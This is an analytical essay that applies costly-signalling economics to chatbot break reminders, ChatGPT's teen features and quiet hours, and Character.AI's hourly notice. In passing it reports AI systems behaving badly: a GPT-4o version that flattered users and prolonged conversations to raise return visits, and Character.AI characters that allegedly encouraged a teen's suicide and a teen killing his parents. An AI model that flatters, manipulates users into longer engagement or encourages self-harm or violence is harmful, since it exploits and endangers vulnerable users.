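# Break reminders, session nudges and conversation-ending features in chat assistants

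## How a product feature can show what a developer wants

Since late 2024, several companies that run AI chatbots have added features that interrupt a conversation, suggest a pause, or end the conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT shows a break reminder that the user can dismiss during long sessions. Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented characters, began showing teenagers a notice after an hour and later barred them from open-ended chat. Anthropic's Claude can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, who then can't send new messages in it.

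Chat assistant developers earn money because people use their products, so a feature that sends people away looks like a sacrifice. It could be evidence that the developer cares about its users (or, in Claude's case, about the possible interests of the model), or it could be publicity. Judging which requires a rough idea of how much money the feature costs the developer, which depends on the kind of use it reduces.

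A session is one continuous stretch of chatbot use. Engagement is how much people use the product, for instance in minutes or messages a day. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Suppose 1,000 subscribers each have one hour-long session a day, and a reminder persuades them to stop after 50 minutes. Engagement falls by a sixth. If all 1,000 still come back the next week and pay the same monthly fee, retention and subscription revenue don't change.

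OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the post that announced the reminders, makes much the same distinction. The company says it cares less about time spent and clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and it expects that people ChatGPT helps will subscribe long term. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) shortened this to return visits over session duration, which omits the point about finishing a task but keeps the commercially important part. A company that lives on subscriptions can give up some usage time with little loss of income, while one that sells advertising by the view earns less when people spend less time.

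### Costly signals

Economists call an action a costly signal when it is credible evidence of a motive or ability because those without it would have to give up too much to copy the action. Spence (1973) developed this idea in *Job Market Signaling* to analyze hiring when employers cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be.

Spence's numerical example has two groups of workers. A Group I worker is worth 1 to the employer and a Group II worker is worth 2, and education doesn't change either value. A level y of education costs a Group I worker y, counting time and effort as well as money, but costs a Group II worker only y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Education short of y* or beyond it doesn't raise a worker's pay, so each worker chooses either zero or y*. Group I workers choose zero if 1 > 2 − y*, and Group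 II workers choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2.

If y* is 1.5, a Group I worker would end up with 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, so he doesn't study. A Group II worker would end up with 1.25 by studying and 1 by not studying, so she does, and the employer can tell them apart. If y* is 0.5, everybody studies and the employer learns nothing from the diploma. If y* is 3, nobody studies. Schooling has to be a greater burden for the workers the employer wants to screen out, because if it were the same burden for both groups, both would make the same choice.

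A signal that anyone can send for free tends to become uninformative. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research on gig-work platforms that let workers mark themselves as available at no charge. At first the mark was useful to employers. The researchers later found that 88.6% of workers claimed to be available for 30 or more hours a week, regardless of how busy they were, and that those who claimed full-time availability accepted invitations barely more often than the rest.

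Two parts of Spence's setting don't fit chatbot companies well. His applicants enter the market rarely and have no reputation for honest signalling to protect, while AI companies make announcements to the same audience all the time. Some time after hiring, his employer also learns how productive the worker is and adjusts. Nobody can observe a developer's motive that directly, so a wrong belief about it can last.

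In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI, including AI companies. They use four kinds of cost, which come from the political scientist Kai Quek's work on signals between states. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek derived the four from two yes-or-no questions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on what happens afterwards.

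| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, later conduct can win some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

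(CSET's one-line definition of a costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender pays if it fails to make good on a promise or threat, really fits only the first row. A sunk cost hurts the sender either way.)

The largest cost of a break reminder is probably an instalment cost. A pop-up takes little engineering, but any drop in use that it causes recurs every month it stays switched on. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also class Anthropic's decision to hold back the first release of Claude as an instalment cost, since the company gave up possible revenue while it waited. Quek distinguishes instalment costs that the sender cannot escape once committed from those it can stop paying. A signal that relies on the second kind may need a tied-hands cost to support it. A company can make a reminder rarer, or remove it, in an update that few people would notice. OpenAI says it will keep tuning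 when and how its reminders appear, which may be good design practice but means that the announcement did not commit the company to any particular loss.

A company's public statements playing down time spent as a goal are also rather weak evidence of what it wants. The company would be somewhat embarrassed if documents showed its teams trying to increase time spent, but outsiders seldom see such documents.

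Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low. The experiments concern international politics and measure what observers believe, which may be wrong. If the result carries over to consumers, a reminder that costs a company little shouldn't earn it much trust, provided people know how little it costs. They may not, because a message asking customers to leave looks expensive. A company that mainly wanted a good image would look for this sort of feature, which seems to cost a lot but actually costs little.

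### When a feature separates the two motives

The reasoning can be shown with a small model of two developers. A safety-motivated developer cares about money, reputation and preventing harm, while an image-motivated developer cares only about money and reputation. Let b be what a developer gains if people believe it is safety-motivated. Let L be the net loss from the feature, which is the revenue it loses, minus the inference cost it saves (what the company pays for the computing behind each reply), minus the legal cost it avoids. Let H be the harm the feature prevents and w the weight the safety-motivated developer gives to that harm, so that wH is the value, in money, that it places on preventing it.

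The image-motivated developer adds the feature if b is at least L. The safety-motivated developer adds it if b + wH is at least L. So the feature separates them, in the sense that only the safety-motivated one adopts it, exactly when

L − wH ≤ b < L.

Some invented numbers show the three possible outcomes. Keep b at 2 throughout.

- With L = 0.1, both developers adopt the feature, since 2 is more than 0.1 before anyone has counted the harm prevented. An observer learns nothing about motive.
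- With L = 5 and wH = 4, the image-motivated developer would pay 5 to gain 2 and declines. The safety-motivated developer gains 2 + 4 = 6 and goes ahead.
- With L = 5 and wH = 1, neither adopts it. The safety-motivated developer does care, but a total gain of 3 doesn't cover a loss of 5. The absence of a feature is therefore poor evidence of indifference.

These three cases match Spence's diploma example with y*, the level of education employers require, set at 0.5, 1.5 and 3. In his model schooling does not raise productivity, whereas a chatbot feature may do some good in itself. A developer that values this good therefore gives up less on balance by adding the feature than one that does not.

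The condition is hard to apply mainly because the public can see the revenue a developer gives up but not the savings that offset it, which makes L hard to estimate. Suppose a feature loses 3 in revenue, saves 1.5 in computing and avoids 1.4 in fines or lawsuits. If b is 2, an outsider who sees only the loss of 3 would count the feature as evidence. But the true L is 0.1, so the feature doesn't meet the condition.

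Saving money on inference is a rival motive for break reminders. On a free plan or a flat monthly fee, a heavy user's extra messages bring in no extra revenue but still use computing. Replies late in a long chat also tend to cost more than early ones, because the model has to process the earlier conversation along with each new message (though developers can store and reuse part of that work). A reminder that shortens the longest sessions could therefore save money on the least profitable users, and L could fall below zero. Even a developer with no interest in safety or its image would then want the feature. iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT Adds Break Reminders and Safer Mental Health Responses* suggests that the reminders indirectly reduce the strain on servers from marathon chats, but this is a guess, and OpenAI gives no such reason in its announcement. Savings on inference more plausibly make a reminder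 cheaper than explain why it exists, because a company that wants to save computing can limit how many messages each user may send, which works far better than a pop-up the user can dismiss.

The gain b is no easier to estimate, and it may differ between the two developers. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs work badly for this, because an aggressive state gains more from being believed than a restrained one does and will accept any cost the restrained one accepts. Companies face far smaller stakes, but a developer with several pending lawsuits may likewise gain more from looking careful than one with a clean record. If b rises from 2 to 6 for the image-motivated developer, that developer also adopts the feature at L = 5, so adoption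 no longer distinguishes the two developers in the second case above.

The value of b also changes over time. Once every chatbot has a break reminder, having one no longer sets a company apart, and the only reputational reason left to offer one is to avoid being the company without it. Motives change too, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. The people who make decisions leave or their aims change, and a signal that was accurate when sent stops being accurate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, claims in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and is now dropping it. This is a critic's opinion rather than a measurement of b, but it describes the kind of gain that b stands for and how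 a company might come to value it less.

Real developers can also have mixed motives. A company can want both to protect its users and to get credit for doing so, and its lawyers, product managers and safety researchers may support the same pop-up for different reasons. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that commercial actors may think about the costs differently from governments. The model can represent mixed motives by letting w take any value instead of sorting developers into two types. A developer that adopts a feature after weighing it up has then shown only that wH is at least L − b. With L = 5 and b = 2, it must value the harm prevented at 3 or more. With L = 0.1, the bound is −1.9, which even a developer that gives harm no weight meets, so adopting the feature doesn't show how much the developer cares.

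A feature can spare users a lot (high H) even if the developer gives up little to offer it (low L), and a sensible safety-motivated developer would start with such features. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents the ability to end conversations as part of a search for "low-cost interventions" that reduce risks to model welfare, the possible interests of an AI system itself. Under the condition above, a low L makes the feature weak evidence about Anthropic's motives but has no bearing on whether it works. Demanding a larger sacrifice as proof of motive also has a downside. In Spence's example, raising y* makes the productive workers give up more for the same wage and leaves the other workers' position unchanged.

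### What to ask about each feature

Companies rarely publish L, b or H, so an outsider has to estimate them from information that is easier to find. The answers to six questions provide most of that information.

- What triggers the feature? A reminder after 20 minutes touches many more sessions than one after three hours, and costs more accordingly. If the company doesn't disclose the trigger, nobody outside can estimate L with any confidence.
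- Is it on by default? An optional reminder mostly reaches people who already wanted to cut down and went looking for help with it. It can be useful to them. It probably costs the company little, because many of them would have cut down anyway.
- Can the user dismiss it? A message that disappears with one tap leaves the decision with the user. A time cap, after which the product stops working for a while whatever the user wants, takes that decision away and should reduce use more.
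- How many users does it reach? A drastic measure can still be cheap if hardly anyone meets it, and Anthropic describes its own feature as one for rare, extreme cases. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers communicate good intentions, uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without performing the action that goes with it. Reach is where a break reminder is most fakeable: a company can announce it to everybody and show it to almost nobody.
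- What did the company say the feature was for? The statement is weak evidence of motive, since it costs almost nothing to make. It does identify the harm that H is supposed to measure, which might be lost sleep, emotional dependence or distress in the model, and it gives critics something to hold the company to.
- Did the company publish results? It could show the reminder to a random half of its users and compare session length, retention and some measure of wellbeing with the other half. Those figures would let outsiders estimate both L and H. They would also expose the company to embarrassment if the feature turned out to do nothing, so a promise to publish them, made before the results are in, is itself a modest costly signal.

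## ChatGPT's break reminders

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's break reminders on 4 August 2025 with a picture of a small pop-up headed "Just checking in". The pop-up asked, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI wrote that people would see these reminders during long sessions, starting that day, but it didn't define a long session. Entrepreneur reported in *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* that OpenAI hadn't announced how often the pop-up would appear.

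The pop-up has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Entrepreneur reported that users must press "Keep chatting" to continue, though anyone who wants a break can leave without pressing either button. "This was helpful" doesn't answer the question in the box, and OpenAI didn't explain what it does. If it only closes the pop-up, users can press it and carry on typing. OpenAI could then count the presses to see how many people liked the reminder or wanted it out of the way, but not how many stopped chatting. Measuring that would take a randomised comparison. OpenAI's announcements about reminders in 2025 and 2026 don't include one, or say how many people see the pop-up. On launch day, 9to5Mac had seen no data and was sceptical that the prompts would work. It added that the changes gave OpenAI some cover from criticism.

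OpenAI presented the reminder as part of its general view of ChatGPT's purpose, writing that its goal "isn't to hold your attention" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Its example was ChatGPT Agent, which can book a doctor's appointment or summarise an inbox while the user does something else. The argument is fair for errands, but it applies less well to someone who opens ChatGPT for company, because they have no task to finish that would make a short session a success.

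In the same post, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o, then the default model, had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called these cases rare. It listed three changes: tools to detect distress, the break reminder, and a new approach to personal dilemmas such as break-ups, which ChatGPT would help users think through instead of telling them what to do. The distress tools address the admitted failure most directly. The reminder, as OpenAI describes it, depends on how long someone has been chatting, so a student revising for an exam and a person developing a delusion would get the same message.

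### The update OpenAI withdrew

The post also briefly mentioned that OpenAI had rolled back an update from earlier in the year that had made the model too agreeable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a much fuller account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

In April 2025 OpenAI A/B tested several candidates for the next version of GPT-4o, giving them to different groups of users and comparing what the users did. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it flattered people and did too much to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday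 25 April, then decided by Sunday to withdraw it after loud complaints. Staff who looked into the failure concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

(The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back to its late March version, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, also counted among the updates that had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company kept it because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.)

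This episode complicates the August post's use of return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH did better on daily return than the alternatives, but OpenAI pulled it within days. People may come back because they got good help or because they enjoyed the flattery, and a count of returning users can't separate the two. OpenAI seems to have recognized at least part of this problem, since it promised to get better at measuring long-term usefulness and not just whether someone liked an answer in the moment, but it didn't say what the better measure would be. A break reminder can shorten a flattering conversation, but it doesn't change the model's manner, so the flattery resumes when the user returns.

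ChatGPT's safeguards were also weakest in long conversations. After the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI later in August, the company acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that tested the newer GPT-5 model that October, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model handled distress much better than GPT-4o but couldn't pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made "meaningful improvements" to its safeguards in long conversations.

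This is probably the best safety argument for interrupting long sessions, although OpenAI didn't make it in the August post. But a pause may not fix the problem, because if the user reopens the same chat in the morning, the model processes the same long history. The break may still give the user some sleep and a chance to doubt what the chatbot told them. A prompt suggesting a new chat would address the degraded safeguards more directly, at least where the chatbot doesn't carry over memories of the old one.

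### The evidence on heavy use

OpenAI already had some evidence about its heaviest users when it designed the reminder. In March 2025 it had published a joint study with the MIT Media Lab, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), which combined a study of ordinary ChatGPT use with a controlled trial.

For the first part, the researchers looked mainly at Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. A language model, rather than a person, read each conversation and answered set questions about it, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether the assistant had used a pet name. The researchers ran these classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one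 day. The power users' conversations had more emotional content on every classifier. But of about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, of whom 981 finished. Each agreed to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant one) and one of three instructions (talk about personal topics, practical topics, or anything), making nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

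On average, participants were a little less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and socialised less than those who spent less. When Phang and colleagues sorted participants into tenths by total time, the groups with the most use showed statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in dependence and problematic use.

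The researchers randomised the version and the topic, but not how long people used ChatGPT, so the trial can't rule out that loneliness led people to use it more. It also had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it can't show what would have happened to participants otherwise. Fewer than four in ten of those recruited completed the trial.

The study added up each person's minutes over 28 days and didn't report the effect of long sessions separately. Someone who has ten ten-minute chats a day uses ChatGPT as much as someone who has one 100-minute chat, but a reminder about long sessions would probably reach only the second person. So the study gave OpenAI a reason to worry about heavy users, but it didn't show that cutting long sessions short would help them.

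If ChatGPT's personality affects how much people use it, OpenAI can probably reduce excessive use more by changing that personality than by adding a pop-up. In the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. This only describes who was in that group, and Phang and colleagues also found that, after controlling for time spent, people using either voice did better on several measures than text users. Still, it fits with what happened with HH, where people returned more often to a version that did more to keep the conversation going.

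The number of people who might benefit is uncertain. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, those shares equal 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Such cases are a tiny share of use, as the company said, but a feature that helped just 1% of these people would help thousands.

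### What a reminder could cost OpenAI

By the time a reminder appears, the user already counts as active for that day, week and month. The reminder can therefore lower OpenAI's stated measures only if it makes people less likely to come back later.

As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people each have one session on a given day. 950 sessions last 10 messages and the other 50 last 60, for a total of 12,500 messages. The pop-up appears to the 50 people with long sessions, and one in ten of them stops 20 messages early. OpenAI loses 5 × 20 = 100 messages, or 0.8% of the total, and still has 1,000 active users. Even if half of the 50 stopped, it would lose only 4% of messages. It would also save the cost of generating the missing replies.

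The true cost could be larger. Free users who stop early won't reach the usage limit that might have led them to pay for a higher one. Some people will find the pop-up patronising and go elsewhere. If long conversations build the habit or attachment that brings people back the next day, shortening them would eventually reduce retention. That loss of retention is the cost to look for, because a reminder that weakened an unhealthy attachment would be working as intended. Retention could also rise, if people who stop before they are tired of the chatbot come back more readily.

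Reporting on OpenAI's internal goals suggests that the company cares a great deal about usage figures that break reminders mostly don't affect. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use, which was controversial among its researchers at the time. In October 2025, two months after the reminders appeared, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

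The New York Times attributes Turley's message to four employees with access to OpenAI's internal chat. The Wall Street Journal separately reported an October "code orange" in which executives pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth, though without the 5% figure (Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She repeated the line from the August post that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

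The 5% goal doesn't strictly contradict the August post, which listed daily return among the things OpenAI watches. A company can try to get more people to open ChatGPT each day without caring how long they stay. But the reporting shows how hard OpenAI was pushing to raise that number and what it was willing to use to do so. In early December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including data on which of two answers people prefer. According to the Journal, training on such signals had increased GPT-4o's daily active users, a bump that one person who worked on the model described as "wow", but had also helped make it sycophantic. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and testing so that ChatGPT can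 be warm "without it becoming overly agreeable".

These pressures continued into 2026, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed another Journal report that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that too many subscribers were still leaving. A company with that problem has more to fear from a pop-up so annoying that people cancel than from someone ending a session ten minutes early, which gives it a commercial reason to keep reminders gentle and fairly rare.

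### Advertising

Advertising makes each minute of use, or at least each message, worth more to OpenAI. In January 2026, the company's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced plans to test ads in the United States on the free plan and on Go, a subscription costing $8 a month. More expensive plans would stay free of ads. The principles for the test included a promise to put user trust and experience ahead of revenue and the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". The news agency AFP, in an article carried by SpaceDaily, took that sentence as an apparent reference to Meta, TikTok and YouTube, whose critics accuse them of maximising engagement to sell more ads.

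The promise goes a bit further than the August post, in which OpenAI said only that it cared more about other things than about time spent. But the promise covers only time. OpenAI planned to put ads at the bottom of answers when a relevant product was available, so its ad revenue depends more on how many answers people get and what they ask about. A team could try to increase either without making time spent its goal. In the example above, a reminder that removed 0.8% of messages would also remove roughly 0.8% of ad revenue if ads were spread evenly over answers.

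The ads aren't spread evenly, however. OpenAI ruled out ads near topics such as health and mental health, and in the accounts of users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. If it applies these rules well, many of the conversations in which a break would matter most carry no ads. Interrupting a teenager's session, or an adult's long conversation about depression, would then cost OpenAI almost no advertising revenue.

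The cost to OpenAI of showing reminders to other adults will have grown as the ads have spread. On 7 May 2026, the company announced that it would extend the pilot to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, in an update to *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (the Thai edition of its post on testing ads). The reminder cost OpenAI almost nothing to add in August 2025 but costs somewhat more now, so keeping it running for adults on the free plan is slightly better evidence of good intentions than launching it was. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI has kept it running at the same rate, because the company never published the rate.

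### More frequent reminders for teenagers

On 16 July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced that teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT would get more frequent break reminders. OpenAI said the reminders should help young people build "balanced technology habits" while leaving them free to use AI for learning and creative work. A month later it made them part of a separate version of the chatbot, described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users go into this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18.

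The announcement of the teen version still gave no threshold. But Duffy reported in CNN's launch-day article, *OpenAI introduces ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, that teenagers get the nudge after 90 minutes of activity within a three-hour window. OpenAI describes the teen reminders as more frequent, so adults presumably have to chat for longer before they see one, or see repeats less often.

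Counting minutes within a window is better than timing one unbroken session, because a teenager can't avoid the reminder by closing the app for a moment. But it misses heavy use that is spread out. A teenager who chats for 25 minutes of every hour uses ChatGPT for five hours over a 12-hour day, but only 75 minutes in any three hours, which is below the 90-minute threshold. In the OpenAI and MIT study, people with the highest total use had the worst outcomes, and this rule doesn't measure total use. The threshold is also high for most people, and a teenager who had a single hour-long conversation late at night wouldn't see a reminder.

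The message has changed too. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the teen reminders stress that ChatGPT is an AI and that users don't have to answer it right away. Legal requirements, which a later section covers, may explain some of this. Telling teenagers that they can answer later seems useful because it removes one reason for staying in the chat. People may feel rude when they leave a friend's question unanswered, and a chatbot that ends its replies with questions or offers can produce the same feeling.

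All of this depends on OpenAI knowing who is a teenager. The Next Web pointed out that the company hadn't said how accurate its age estimates were in testing. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment for the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. OpenAI promised in its August announcement to "measure and publish" what it learns about the teen version. It mentioned new test results for how its models handle sensitive topics but didn't commit to publishing figures on break reminders.

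### Quiet hours

ChatGPT also has quiet hours, a much stronger tool than break reminders, which block a teenager's account from using ChatGPT at times set in advance. OpenAI introduced them with its parental controls in autumn 2025. They are off unless somebody sets them, and the screenshot in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* shows them switched off. To set them, a parent must first link their account to the teenager's, which requires one of them to send an invitation and the other to accept it, and then pick a start and an end time.

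OpenAI now lets parents schedule several blocked windows, according to its help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. An earlier version of the page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed a limit of one window at a time, so a parent who blocked the night couldn't also block the school day. The block covers ChatGPT Work as well as ordinary chat, and the teenager can't change it while the accounts are linked. But either side can unlink the accounts at any time, and if the teenager does, the parent gets a notification and loses control of the settings.

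(News reports differ from OpenAI on one point. CNN and The Next Web both wrote that teenagers or parents can set quiet hours, while OpenAI's own pages describe only parents doing so. OpenAI does let teenagers set "study hours", when new chats start in a mode that guides them through a problem, but these don't block anything.)

| | Adult reminder | Teen reminder | Quiet hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Adults in long sessions | Users who say they are under 18 or whom OpenAI estimates to be | Teenagers whose parents have linked accounts and set a schedule |
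| On by default | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trigger | Unpublished | 90 minutes of activity within three hours | Time of day |
| Effect | A suggestion to take a break | A suggestion, made more often | ChatGPT is unavailable |
| How to carry on | Press a button | Ignore the suggestion | Unlink the accounts, which alerts the parent |

For a teenager who has them, quiet hours are plainly stronger than a reminder. Someone absorbed in a conversation at 1 a.m. is badly placed to judge whether to take a break, and with quiet hours someone else has already made that decision. But quiet hours only limit when a teenager can use ChatGPT, not for how long, so a teenager blocked from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. could still spend the whole evening on it.

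The other weakness is reach. Torney and Radesky argue from experience with social media that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand them or don't adopt them, and they note that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many families have linked accounts. The comparison between the two features depends heavily on that number. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teenagers see a break reminder on a given night, and 10 of them stop 30 minutes earlier. The reminder then removes 300 minutes of use. If quiet hours also prevent 30 minutes per teenager, they would match that by being active on 10 of the 1,000 accounts. They would remove five times as much on 50 accounts and a fifth as much on 2. OpenAI could replace these invented figures with real ones from its own records.

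Neither feature for teenagers is likely to cost OpenAI much money. Its plan for its advertising test excluded under-18s, so their extra messages mainly add to its computing bill, and quiet hours reduce usage only in families where a parent has decided to limit it. OpenAI does risk losing teenagers to rival chatbots without such limits before they are old enough to see ads. But the features also offer it some protection from the lawsuits over young users that CNN listed in its report on the launch. One of these, which Florida brought in June 2026, accused the company of getting minors addicted to a tool with "no parental oversight".

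## Character.AI's hourly notice and its later ban on open-ended teen chat

Character.AI promised its users a break notice in October 2024, more than nine months before OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT. People mostly use Character.AI for companionship, romance or role-play, so a short session rarely means they have finished a task.

Character.AI announced the notice as part of a set of safety changes that it introduced on the day the family of Sewell Setzer III sued it, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, had died by suicide earlier that year. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he had become obsessed with one of the characters and that it encouraged him to end his life, as TIME later recounted. The suit claims that Character.AI and its founders knowingly designed and marketed a predatory chatbot to children, according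 to a summary that Common Sense Media (2024) published a day or so later. Some of the work on the safety changes had probably started earlier, but the date suggests that the case prompted the announcement.

### What appeared after an hour

Character.AI would send users a notification after an hour on the platform asking whether they wanted to keep going, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The company also promised more prominent disclaimers that its characters aren't real people.

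Character.AI then promised the notice again in an update called "The Next Chapter", which Futurism covered. The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reported that the company was still "in the process" of adding it in December. The October announcement therefore seems to have described a plan more than a finished feature, though the plan received at least three rounds of press coverage.

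TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported in December 2024 that all users would get the notice after an hour of talking to a chatbot. Character.AI said that adults would later be able to change some of the time settings and that under-18s would have less freedom to do so. At that point, teenagers could dismiss the notice by clicking a box. According to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), the company said that "eventually" they wouldn't be able to, which could mean anything from a banner that stays on the screen to a forced pause.

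Parents had no role in these measures at first. Axios described two lawsuits involving three teenagers, all of whose parents said they hadn't known their children used Character.AI. In March 2025 the company added a weekly report for parents, which shows a teenager's average daily time on the service and the characters they talk to most, but not the content of their chats, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). The report covers total use, which the hourly notice can miss.

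The second lawsuit shows another weakness of a notice that appears outside the conversation. Parents in Texas filed it in December 2024 with screenshots of a message in which a character encouraged a teenager to kill his parents for restricting his screen time, Axios (2024) reported. That is an extreme case. Still, a pop-up suggesting a break is a weak influence if the character on the same screen is arguing for the opposite. (A later section covers companion apps whose characters plead with users who say goodbye.)

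Character.AI still had the notice a year later. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article from October 2025, lists time-spent notifications among the company's existing protections for teenagers.

### How many sessions last an hour

Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, found that the average Character.AI app user spent 98 minutes a day on the app in 2024. The notice's one-hour threshold looks low by comparison, and it is lower than the 90 minutes after which ChatGPT now nudges teenagers. The average doesn't show that most users saw the notice every day.

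Ten people can average 98 minutes of chat a day in ways that trigger different numbers of notices. All ten see the notice if each has one 98-minute session, but none do if each has seven 14-minute sessions. If one person chats for eight hours without stopping and the other nine chat for about 56 minutes each, only the first person gets a notice, with seven hours of chatting still to come.

The third pattern is probably closest to the truth in one respect, because time spent on entertainment apps tends to be very uneven, and a few heavy users can raise the average far above the typical user's total. Who sees the notice also depends on exactly what the company times. Some reports describe the notice as appearing after an hour on the platform, and others after an hour-long session. If the clock keeps running through short breaks, the person with seven 14-minute chats also gets the notice.

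Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive after the notice was announced, later put average use at 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. The article compares this with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. The fall from 98 minutes to 80 isn't evidence that the notice worked, because the first figure is an outside estimate for the app and the second came from the company. Character.AI also tightened its filters and changed its models in the meantime.

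### Could the notice have saved money?

Character.AI claimed in the summer of 2024 that serving an hour of conversation cost it less than one cent, according to 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore*. That figure allows a rough test of whether the company might have wanted shorter sessions to save money on computing.

Someone who chats for 98 minutes every day uses 49 hours in a 30-day month, which costs the company under 49 cents at that price. If this person cut back by 5% because of the notice, which seems generous given that one click closes it, the company would save less than 2.5 cents a month. The Decoder reports 20 million monthly users. If all of them chatted that much and cut back by 5%, the company would save less than $500,000 a month. The real figure would be far lower because many monthly users don't open the app every day.

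The revenue at risk was small too. A subscription cost $9.99 a month however long the subscriber chatted, and free users paid nothing. Users first spotted ads in the middle of chats in October 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), so when Character.AI announced the notice, a free user who stopped early probably cost it almost nothing that day. The main risk was that some people would lose the habit and not return.

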